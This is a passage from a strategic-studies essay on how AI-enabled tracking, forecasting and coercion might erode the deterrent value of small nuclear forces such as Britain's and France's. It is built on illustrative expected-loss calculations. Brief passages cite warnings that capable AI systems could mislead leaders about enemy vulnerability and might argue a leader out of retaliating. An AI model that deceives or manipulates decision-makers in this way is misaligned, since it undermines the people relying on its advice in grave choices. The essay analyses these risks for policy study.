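It is less clear whether a small state could keep this up against an opponent with much better AI. The defender knows its own forces, and it would keep that advantage even if its software was worse. But an attacker that had watched those forces for years, or had a spy in the programme, would have some of that knowledge too. Deception can also leave the defender worse off. If the attacker recognises the decoy trucks, it can ignore them, and the defender has lost money it could have spent on real ones.

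### How AI could justify more confidence

Continuous tracking would help an attacker more than a better search would. An attacker that followed a truck from its garage and never lost sight of it would not have to find the truck again or wonder whether it was a decoy. The attacker could also keep testing its tracking system by predicting where each truck would go next and checking. After many thousands of predictions, it would have good evidence of how often the system was wrong.

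Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks AI already makes it possible to track moving targets that used to be safe. He compares this to car insurers' phone apps, which record how fast and where customers drive and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. An attacker could build a similar picture of a missile unit from phones, cameras, satellites and hacked computers. Netting might hide the missile truck, but the defender would also have to hide or fake the movements of its crew, fuel and guards, and keep all the false evidence consistent. The danger is serious for mobile missiles but smaller for submarines, which leave plenty of evidence in port but very little in deep water.

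An attacker could also check one sensor against another that works differently. If two tracking systems each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. With the other numbers from the first example, the overall risk falls from 5.9 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. But if half of each system's mistakes come from a cause that affects both, the risk is about 3.6 per cent. Two AI systems trained on the same recordings of submarines could easily make the same mistake, so one report from a spy in the dockyard might be more useful than ten checks by systems like these.

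As Pimpale argues, missile defences would also help the attacker by intercepting warheads that its first strike missed. If they had an 80 per cent chance of stopping every warhead that survived a tracking failure, the minimum risk in the first example would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is probably too generous, because such a failure could leave dozens of warheads to intercept.

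Simulation would help less. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulated crises with language models, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. He argues that AI is most useful for showing planners many ways a war could go and exposing their assumptions. He also warns against overconfidence in simple models. An attacker could use simulations to find weaknesses in its plan that its officers had missed, but if its data has the wrong number of submarines, every simulation will contain the same mistake.

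An AI system's good record at forecasting other events would not show that an attacker could trust it to predict whether a disarming nuclear strike would succeed. Pruet and colleagues write that AI now forecasts world events about as accurately as experts do. People can score those forecasts because elections and wars happen fairly often. Nobody has ever attempted a disarming nuclear strike, so nobody can tell how often a system that predicts success with 99 per cent confidence would be right.

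### An attacker that is wrongly confident

Everything so far assumes that the attacker would notice its own uncertainty. Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so if it didn't notice, a small force could fail to deter it even though the force could retaliate. Suppose that retaliation would do damage of 1,000, the attacker would gain 10 by attacking, and the true chance of retaliation is 20 per cent. The expected loss from retaliation is then 200, far more than the gain. But an attacker that put the chance at 0.1 per cent would expect to lose only 1, so it would attack.

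Calabria (2026) warns in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that AI could cause this kind of error by making leaders think an enemy's forces are more vulnerable than they are. Calabria expects more capable systems to make fewer routine mistakes but to be better at misleading people. Users who had seen a system locate trucks correctly for years might also trust it about submarines, even though it had no comparable record with them.

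The people using it would also have weaknesses, and McDermott (2026) lists four in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*. Leaders tend to be overconfident, and to expect their own plans to go more smoothly than similar plans usually do. They trust a conclusion too much when the evidence for it fits together neatly, even if the evidence is poor. They also let one prominent goal, such as national security, crowd out the others. McDermott thinks these habits are more dangerous in personal dictatorships, where few institutions can restrain the leader. She also thinks that AI built from human material often magnifies human biases, though her example is sexist content, which is very different from an estimate of how many missiles would survive. Still, people are likely to put too much trust in a neat picture assembled from thousands of sensors.

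*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, provides some experimental support for this concern. It links cyber weapons against nuclear command systems to inadvertent nuclear use, and suggests that misplaced certainty may play a part.

Repeating the estimate increases the danger. Suppose a government reviews its chances every year, and each review has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would work. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake over 20 years is 33 per cent. Most of these mistakes would do no harm, because the government would have no reason to attack that year. But a government that looked for an opportunity and acted on the first favourable estimate would be especially likely to act on a wrong one.

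Many leaders would be more sceptical. Nikita Lalwani asked on 80,000 Hours whether an American president would simply believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with a stated certainty of 100 per cent. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". That doubt would probably protect a small state for some time, though it would fade as leaders relied more on AI for other important decisions. Advice from an AI system could also dissuade a leader from a bad attack, if its developers had rewarded the system for pointing out what could go wrong.

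The defender might not know that it had to correct a mistake. Winter-Levy points out that if an attacker used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collected, other states might see no change. According to Pimpale, an attacker could reveal its new abilities and try to make the other side give in, which would avoid a war but give the defender time to respond. Or it could keep them secret and strike without warning. Fewer critics would examine a secret programme's claims, so the attacker that gave the least warning might also be the most likely to have misjudged its abilities.

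### What secrecy does for a small state

Any force that survives by hiding must keep its weapons' locations secret, but keeping their number secret helps some states much more than others. Britain is publicly known to have four missile submarines, so an attacker that had found four would know it had found them all. An attacker that had found 130 Chinese missile trucks could not be sure there were no more, and China relied on this kind of doubt for decades.

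Concealing the number of warheads, as France has done since March 2026, does little to protect them, because sinking a submarine destroys all the warheads aboard. Secrecy matters more for missile defence, because an attacker that doesn't know whether a submarine carries 40 warheads or 80 has to buy enough interceptors for 80.

Hiding the number of submarines at sea could be more useful. If Britain put roofs over its docks, satellites could no longer count the submarines in port. An attacker following one submarine might then estimate a 20 per cent chance that a second was at sea, much higher than the 1 per cent risk in its model. A roof costs far less than a submarine. But roofs would not help if drones were watching the harbour entrance, and Britain would still have to send out a second submarine often enough to make the possibility believable.

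Secrecy can reduce a deterrent's credibility because it hides a state's strengths as well as its weaknesses. If the state says nothing about its patrols, an attacker might conclude that extra submarines are at sea or that all of them have broken down. Secrecy therefore makes the attacker's estimate less reliable but doesn't consistently raise it. It suits a small state facing a cautious attacker, who will allow for the worst, but it is dangerous against an optimistic one, who will assume that whatever is hidden is in the attacker's favor.

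Secrecy also makes other states nervous. Geist and Blumenthal expect that if deception becomes easier, governments will feel less secure and find it harder to build trust, since each will suspect that what the other reveals is staged. A rival that can't count a small force may build more weapons and sensors to be safe, which the small state wants to avoid. A secret can also leak without its owner finding out, so a state that relied on one hidden reserve could feel safe for years after an attacker had found it.

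A small state does best to show that it can retaliate while hiding how it would do so. Britain and France do this to some extent. Both say that they always have a submarine at sea, and both test their missiles publicly, but neither reveals where its submarines patrol. Openness also carries risks, because an attacker that wanted to believe British missiles would not work could point to Britain's two consecutive failed test launches, in 2016 and 2024.

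## What a small arsenal can still prevent

Britain, France and China wanted their nuclear weapons to prevent more than a disarming strike. *Minimum Nuclear Deterrence Research* (Giles, Cleary and Ledgerwood, 2003), a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, lists the dangers they had in mind, including nuclear blackmail, conventional invasion and nuclear attacks on cities. An attacker that expects to destroy almost every weapon in a small force, but knows it could be wrong, might still avoid some of these acts for fear of retaliation.

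### What secure weapons never prevented

Even weapons certain to survive do not prevent every hostile act. Argentina had no nuclear weapons when it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 from Britain, which had submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles. Ukraine had none when its troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Both governments presumably believed that their opponent's missiles would work, but that its leaders would not fire them over the territory at stake.

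Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence has never ended coercion, intense competition or even the risk of outright war. In his view, it makes the outcome of a contest depend less on wealth and numbers of weapons, and more on which side cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. This limits coercion, because pushing a nuclear state too hard over its territory or its government's survival could start a nuclear war. By his figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little leverage over anything Russian leaders care about enough.

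An arsenal that fails to prevent sanctions may still keep them from achieving their aim. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but still cannot make it give way on what it values most. Nuclear weapons explain only part of this, since North Korea resisted American pressure for decades before it had any.

### How long each protection lasts

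In the inequality p × D > V, p is the chance that the weapons survive, the leader fires them and they arrive. The table combines survival and arrival into one probability, which falls from 95 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance of firing depends on what the attacker has done. Each of the last four columns gives the attacker's expected loss, with damage fixed at 1,000, and shows whether it exceeds the gain. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

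| Hostile act | Gain (V) | Chance that the leader fires | 95% survive and arrive | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion and occupation | 30 | 50% | 475: deters | 50: deters | 5: fails | 0.5: fails |
| Disarming strike that spares cities | 20 | 25% | 238: deters | 25: deters | 2.5: fails | 0.25: fails |
| Military pressure on an ally | 10 | 3% | 28.5: deters | 3: fails | 0.3: fails | 0.03: fails |
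| Limited attack on the state itself | 3 | 1% | 9.5: deters | 1: fails | 0.1: fails | 0.01: fails |
| Economic or political coercion | 2 | 0.1% | 0.95: fails | 0.1: fails | 0.01: fails | 0.001: fails |

On these numbers, the force stops protecting an ally once the chance of survival and arrival falls to 33 per cent, and stops preventing limited attacks at 30 per cent. It deters a disarming strike until the chance falls to 8 per cent, and an invasion until it falls to 6 per cent. It never deters coercion. The fixed damage figure overstates what a force of many separate launchers can deter.

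Protection against invasion lasts longest because a leader who is about to lose the country has the least reason to hold back. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. If the defender can still destroy some of the attacker's cities, invading it is dangerous, however good the attacker's drones are. An invasion also takes weeks or months, which gives the defender time to use any weapon the attacker missed.

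A disarming strike that spares the cities is a little harder to deter, because the defender's leader is less likely to fire back. But the strike gains the attacker nothing by itself, so its value depends on whether the attacker then wants to invade, make demands or only feel safer.

A small arsenal protects allies much less well than it protects its owner. Giles and colleagues found that all three governments doubted that a state would risk its own cities for another country. The British worried that Washington would not risk New York to save London, and the Chinese came to believe that it would not risk Los Angeles for Taipei. The same doubt applies to any country that relies on Britain or France.

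De Gaulle tried to reduce this doubt by pointing to geography. In secret instructions to his military chiefs in 1964, he said that France should feel threatened as soon as an enemy entered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands or Luxembourg. That was believable because an army in any of those countries could soon reach France. A similar claim about Estonia would be less believable. If French submarines became easier to find, the forward deterrence that Macron offered his allies in 2026 would probably weaken well before France's ability to protect itself did.

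### The squeeze

In the 1 per cent column, the force prevents nothing, not even limited attacks or coercion. As p falls, the expected loss no longer outweighs the attacker's gains from a large attack. It could still outweigh smaller gains, so Gallois's reasoning seems to imply that a weakened force should prevent minor attacks. If the leader was certain to fire, a 1 per cent chance of survival and arrival would give an expected loss of 10, more than the attacker would gain from a limited attack or coercion. But a leader is least likely to risk the country's destruction over such matters, and few people ever believed the threat to do so.

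A small arsenal deters much more easily when the defender cares far more about the outcome than the attacker does. Suppose that conquering a poor or distant country would gain the attacker only 4, instead of 30, and that the country's leader still has a 50 per cent chance of firing. A 1 per cent chance that the weapons survive and reach their target then gives the attacker an expected loss of 5, which exceeds the gain. Gallois made this argument about Switzerland, and it still holds for a state that nobody has much reason to conquer.

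Governments have also planned smaller nuclear strikes to make threats over small matters more believable. According to Ainslie, Britain added limited options to its national plans in December 1978. If the Soviet Union attacked a few targets in Britain, a few Vulcan bombers would respond proportionately. Officials thought Polaris unsuitable for this because they saw it as a last resort, to be fired all at once. When the ministry reviewed its targeting in 1981, the head of the air force wanted to reserve some Trident missiles for limited strikes, while the head of the navy insisted on a single target list and a single decision to fire.

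A smaller strike does less damage, but a leader is more likely to order it. If it did 100 units of damage and there was a 30 per cent chance that the leader would order it in response to a limited attack, it would deter that attack until the chance of surviving and reaching the target fell to 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the larger strike. Giles and colleagues concluded that all three countries had apparently allowed for a nuclear warning shot, although China publicly denied it.

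Interest in such options has revived in Britain. The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* sets out ways to strengthen the British force. It argues that keeping one submarine on patrol suited the 1990s and 2000s, but that Russia is now more willing to take risks and the United States is likely to reduce its forces in Europe.

But limited strikes would be a poor response to an attacker with an AI advantage. A submarine that fires one missile reveals roughly where it is, so a state with one boat at sea might lose its remaining missiles after a single warning shot.

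A state could instead make retaliation automatic. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that this might appeal to weaker states losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. If automation raised the chance of firing after a disarming strike from 25 per cent to nearly 100, the weapons would need only about a 2 per cent chance of surviving and reaching their targets to deter an attack. Automation would not prevent coercion such as sanctions, because no state would program a machine to start a nuclear war over them. A false alarm could also destroy both countries.

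A small dispute can also become dangerous without a leader deciding to fire. Winter-Levy noted that Russia can respond to pressure with moves that raise the risk of escalation or of a nuclear accident. A state with a secure force can do this by putting its weapons on alert. If its force is exposed, going on alert might persuade the attacker to destroy it at once.

The attacker has good reason to leave the arsenal alone in a minor dispute. Sinking a British missile submarine over fishing rights would turn the dispute into a fight for Britain's survival. As long as the attacker holds back, the submarine's missiles are almost certain to survive, however good the attacker's sensors are. The table therefore exaggerates how much near-perfect counterforce would change small disputes, unless the attacker could follow the submarine constantly and sink it as it prepared to launch.

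### Coercion without a strike

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a state far ahead in AI could gain a great deal without attacking the arsenal. It could build overwhelming conventional forces, then demand one concession at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war. In the paper's example, the United States might combine military superiority with propaganda that convinced China's elite their country would lose a war over Taiwan. The United States could also slow China's industry and military research through attacks that nobody could trace with confidence. Nuclear weapons are of little use against such attacks, because a leader is unlikely to fire without knowing who is responsible.

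The essay also concludes that AI might be able to talk a leader out of retaliating if the leader had no help, but probably not if the leader's own AI systems were checking the arguments.

The main danger for the attacker is that it can't tell which demand will go too far. A leader might put up with a great deal and then react violently to something minor that touched on personal honour. How much this matters depends on whether the defender's weapons would survive an attack.

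Suppose the attacker makes 50 demands, each worth 2, and each has a 1 per cent chance of making the leader fire. That chance is ten times the one for coercion in the table, because a long series of demands starts to threaten the state's independence. The chance that the leader fires at some point is then about 40 per cent. The attacker can gain at most 100 from the demands. Its expected loss is about 375 if the weapons have a 95 per cent chance of surviving and reaching their targets, but only about 40 if they have a 10 per cent chance.

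Slow coercion could therefore work against a vulnerable force, even though it would be reckless against a secure one. An attacker that could disarm a small state might gain more by making demands than by striking.

Past cases give some reason to doubt that the demands would succeed. Winter-Levy described the record of using sanctions, cyber operations and information operations against nuclear states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". He also noted that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far better technology, and neither opponent had nuclear weapons. These two defeats show that a weaker state can resist for reasons unrelated to its arsenal. They are less helpful for judging how a government would behave if it knew its opponent could probably destroy its nuclear force within hours.

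### If the prize is lasting dominance

The table keeps the attacker's gain fixed as p falls, but a large lead in AI could raise the gain as well. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the possibility of a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to prevail in every kind of competition and to keep that position indefinitely. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to advanced AI in which the winner gains this kind of dominance and the loser gets almost nothing.

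If disarming a rival would secure such a prize, the gain might be 200 instead of 20. The weapons would then need an 80 per cent chance of surviving and arriving to deter a disarming strike, compared with 8 per cent in the table. If the gain were 300, even weapons that were certain to survive and arrive would not deter the strike, unless the leader became more likely to fire.

This is a bigger problem for China than for Britain or France. The United States might remove its only serious competitor in AI by disarming China. Disarming Britain would bring no comparable benefit, though a state that wanted permanent dominance might want to eliminate every nuclear force it did not control. It would then have to escape retaliation from several countries. If it had a 90 per cent chance of doing so against each of four countries, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 66 per cent chance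 of escaping retaliation from all of them.

Tan finds that even an enormous risk of disaster may not slow a race to build AI. If an AI disaster would harm all competitors equally, no matter who caused it, they face that risk whether they race or wait, so it gives them no reason to wait. But a state can avoid nuclear retaliation by not attacking, so the damage it would suffer is still a reason not to strike first, unless its government expects a nuclear war whatever it does.

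The defender would also be more desperate if the attacker had more to gain. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that governments might risk nuclear war to stop another state from gaining a decisive advantage, because they would see it as a threat to their existence as sovereign states. If this raised the leader's chance of firing from 25 to 75 per cent, the weapons would need a 27 per cent chance of surviving and reaching their targets, instead of 80 per cent. That would help deterrence but make the crisis more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire even if no state could carry one out.

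Many strategists would reject this calculation because they don't believe that leaders trade cities for expected gains. Giles and colleagues reported a growing belief, including among Chinese military planners, that the United States would not risk losing even one city. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess what losing an AI race would mean, so they may fear the war more. He notes that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union, although no Soviet bomb could have hit an American city in return. He attributes this partly to moral and political limits, which would restrain some attackers even if p was zero.

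This reply is strong when the chance of losing a city is 10 per cent but much weaker when it is 0.1 per cent, because governments already accept small risks of nuclear war for smaller benefits. The United States and Russia, for example, do so by keeping missiles ready to launch on warning.

### Leaving the attacker weaker than its rivals

A few surviving warheads could also make the attacker lose its place among the great powers. Gallois argued that when two superpowers were roughly equal, a third nuclear state could cripple one and so give the other the advantage. General Guy Méry, head of the French armed forces, and Prime Minister Raymond Barre both made this argument in 1977.

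British planners had been working on the same idea since at least 1960. That February, JIGSAW, a group that studied all-out war, gave the chiefs of staff a report with an annex on denying the Soviet Union an advantage in the East-West balance. According to Ainslie, this idea interested the Ministry of Defence and may have influenced the five-city standard of 1962. A 1972 report explained that standard on the grounds that Soviet leaders would not accept damage that set them back in their "struggle to overtake the United States and dominate the world". In 1979 defence staff added that the Soviet Union would be dangerously exposed to the United States, or even to China, if it lost its command centres.

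A small force can be much more useful against an attacker with a close rival, because retaliation would also make the attacker fall behind that rival. Suppose the attacker counts the destruction from retaliation as a loss of 100 and falling behind its rival as a further loss of 400. An attack that would gain it 10 is then not worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is above 2 per cent. Without a close rival, the chance would have to be above 10 per cent.

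But the effect depends on the rival being close in strength. If the attacker has a strength of 100 and its rival 95, losing a tenth of that strength puts the attacker behind. If the rival has only 50, the attacker is still far ahead after the same loss. A state with a commanding lead in AI would therefore have much less to fear from this kind of loss, especially if it had disarmed the rival in the same attack.

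A small arsenal can still help deter a state that is strong but not dominant, because that state must keep enough weapons to deter its other rivals. If China wanted to attack Britain or France, it would also have to consider the United States. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an attacker might have to use many warheads on large areas of ocean to be sure of destroying submarines, and that China has only about 600. The more it used, the fewer it would have left to deter the United States. Cooperation between great powers would weaken this effect, because an attacker has less to fear from a rival that has agreed not to exploit its depleted arsenal.

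De Gaulle had another way of using a third country. In private he called the French force a "starter" that could set off the much larger American one, because the United States would find it hard to stay out of a war once it had become nuclear. This made France's force more frightening than its size alone would have. The same approach would help little against an attacker that could also disarm the United States, and not at all if the United States were the attacker.

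### Collapse, gradual decline or a lasting residue

Some analysts expect deterrence to fail suddenly. Pimpale lists the tasks an attacker must accomplish at the same time, including preventing a launch on warning and destroying every submarine and mobile launcher. Failing at any one of them could ruin the attack, so an attacker might make great progress for years without making a strike more attractive. Once the attacker solved the last problem, the small force would lose most of its value at once. This argument fits Britain best, because its force depends on one submarine staying hidden.

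Others expect a small arsenal's value to decline gradually. Winter-Levy called this the "damage limitation" view, which has long been American policy. Its supporters think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Each improvement in the attacker's weapons and defences would make its threats more believable and the defender more willing to compromise, even if the attacker could never be sure of destroying every weapon. The usual objection is that a president who would not give up one city has no reason to care whether the country would lose two or 20. That is probably true in a minor dispute, but less so if the president thinks the country's future is at stake.

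The third view, more common among academics, is that almost any remaining risk of retaliation preserves most of a force's deterrent value. Winter-Levy said the effect on the United States would be devastating if even 10 per cent of Russian or Chinese warheads got through. This argument is much stronger for larger forces, since 10 per cent of the warheads on one British submarine is only four.

Fearon offers the best version of this view for a very small force. He stresses that nobody can test a disarming strike beforehand. He also argues that a state facing perfect missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, noting that drug smugglers get past border controls despite great efforts to stop them. But a small state has few warheads, so it could not tolerate losing many of them the way smugglers tolerate losing shipments. If one were found in a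 foreign city, it could also start the war it was supposed to prevent.

For one attacker considering one act, Pimpale's picture is the most accurate, because the attacker either thinks the risk is worth taking or does not. But the level of risk needed to deter differs for each act and each leader, so a force that slowly became more exposed would lose its value in steps. It would protect allies least reliably and its owner's territory longest. Fearon is probably right that a 10 per cent chance of losing several cities would prevent most invasions. A 1 per cent chance might be enough if the attacker had little to gain. There is no good evidence that a 0.1 per cent chance would stop a government from doing something it badly wanted to do.

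### Buying time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that existing nuclear weapons will mainly delay an attack. An attacker that is unsure of success will wait, and the defender can use that time to improve its AI and make its weapons harder to destroy. Those improvements give the attacker new doubts, which prolongs the delay. The author thinks China could keep this up because it has its own AI industry, so the United States would probably not be able to disarm it.

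The author thinks small nuclear powers are much easier to disarm or coerce. They have fewer warheads for defences to stop and fewer kinds of launcher, and most of them depend more on other countries. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food. Without advanced AI, the essay argues, a small state could not make good use of the time its weapons gave it, and would eventually become dependent on a stronger state.

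The argument about numbers and launchers is sound. The claim that a state without its own AI would waste the time is too strong, because some of the most useful improvements, such as sending a second submarine to sea or adding decoys to missiles, do not require advanced AI. The attacker's lead might also shrink while the attacker waited. But the essay is right that delay helps only a government that uses the time. Britain and France need many years to build a submarine, so they would have to start before an attacker had shown that it could find the ones they have.

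The essay's prediction of economic decline is harder to judge. The essay compares Russia's future with the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, when it had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. The author thinks that the cost of competing with a richer rival contributed to the collapse and that no number of warheads could have prevented it. North Korea is a counterexample, since its government has survived extreme poverty and isolation, though with Chinese help.

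Britain and France are far richer than North Korea and have more allies, so economic pressure alone is unlikely to make them give up their weapons soon. Britain is especially vulnerable to pressure from Washington because it draws its Trident missiles from a shared stock that the United States maintains. An American government could run down the British force over several years by withholding that support, without having to find its submarines.
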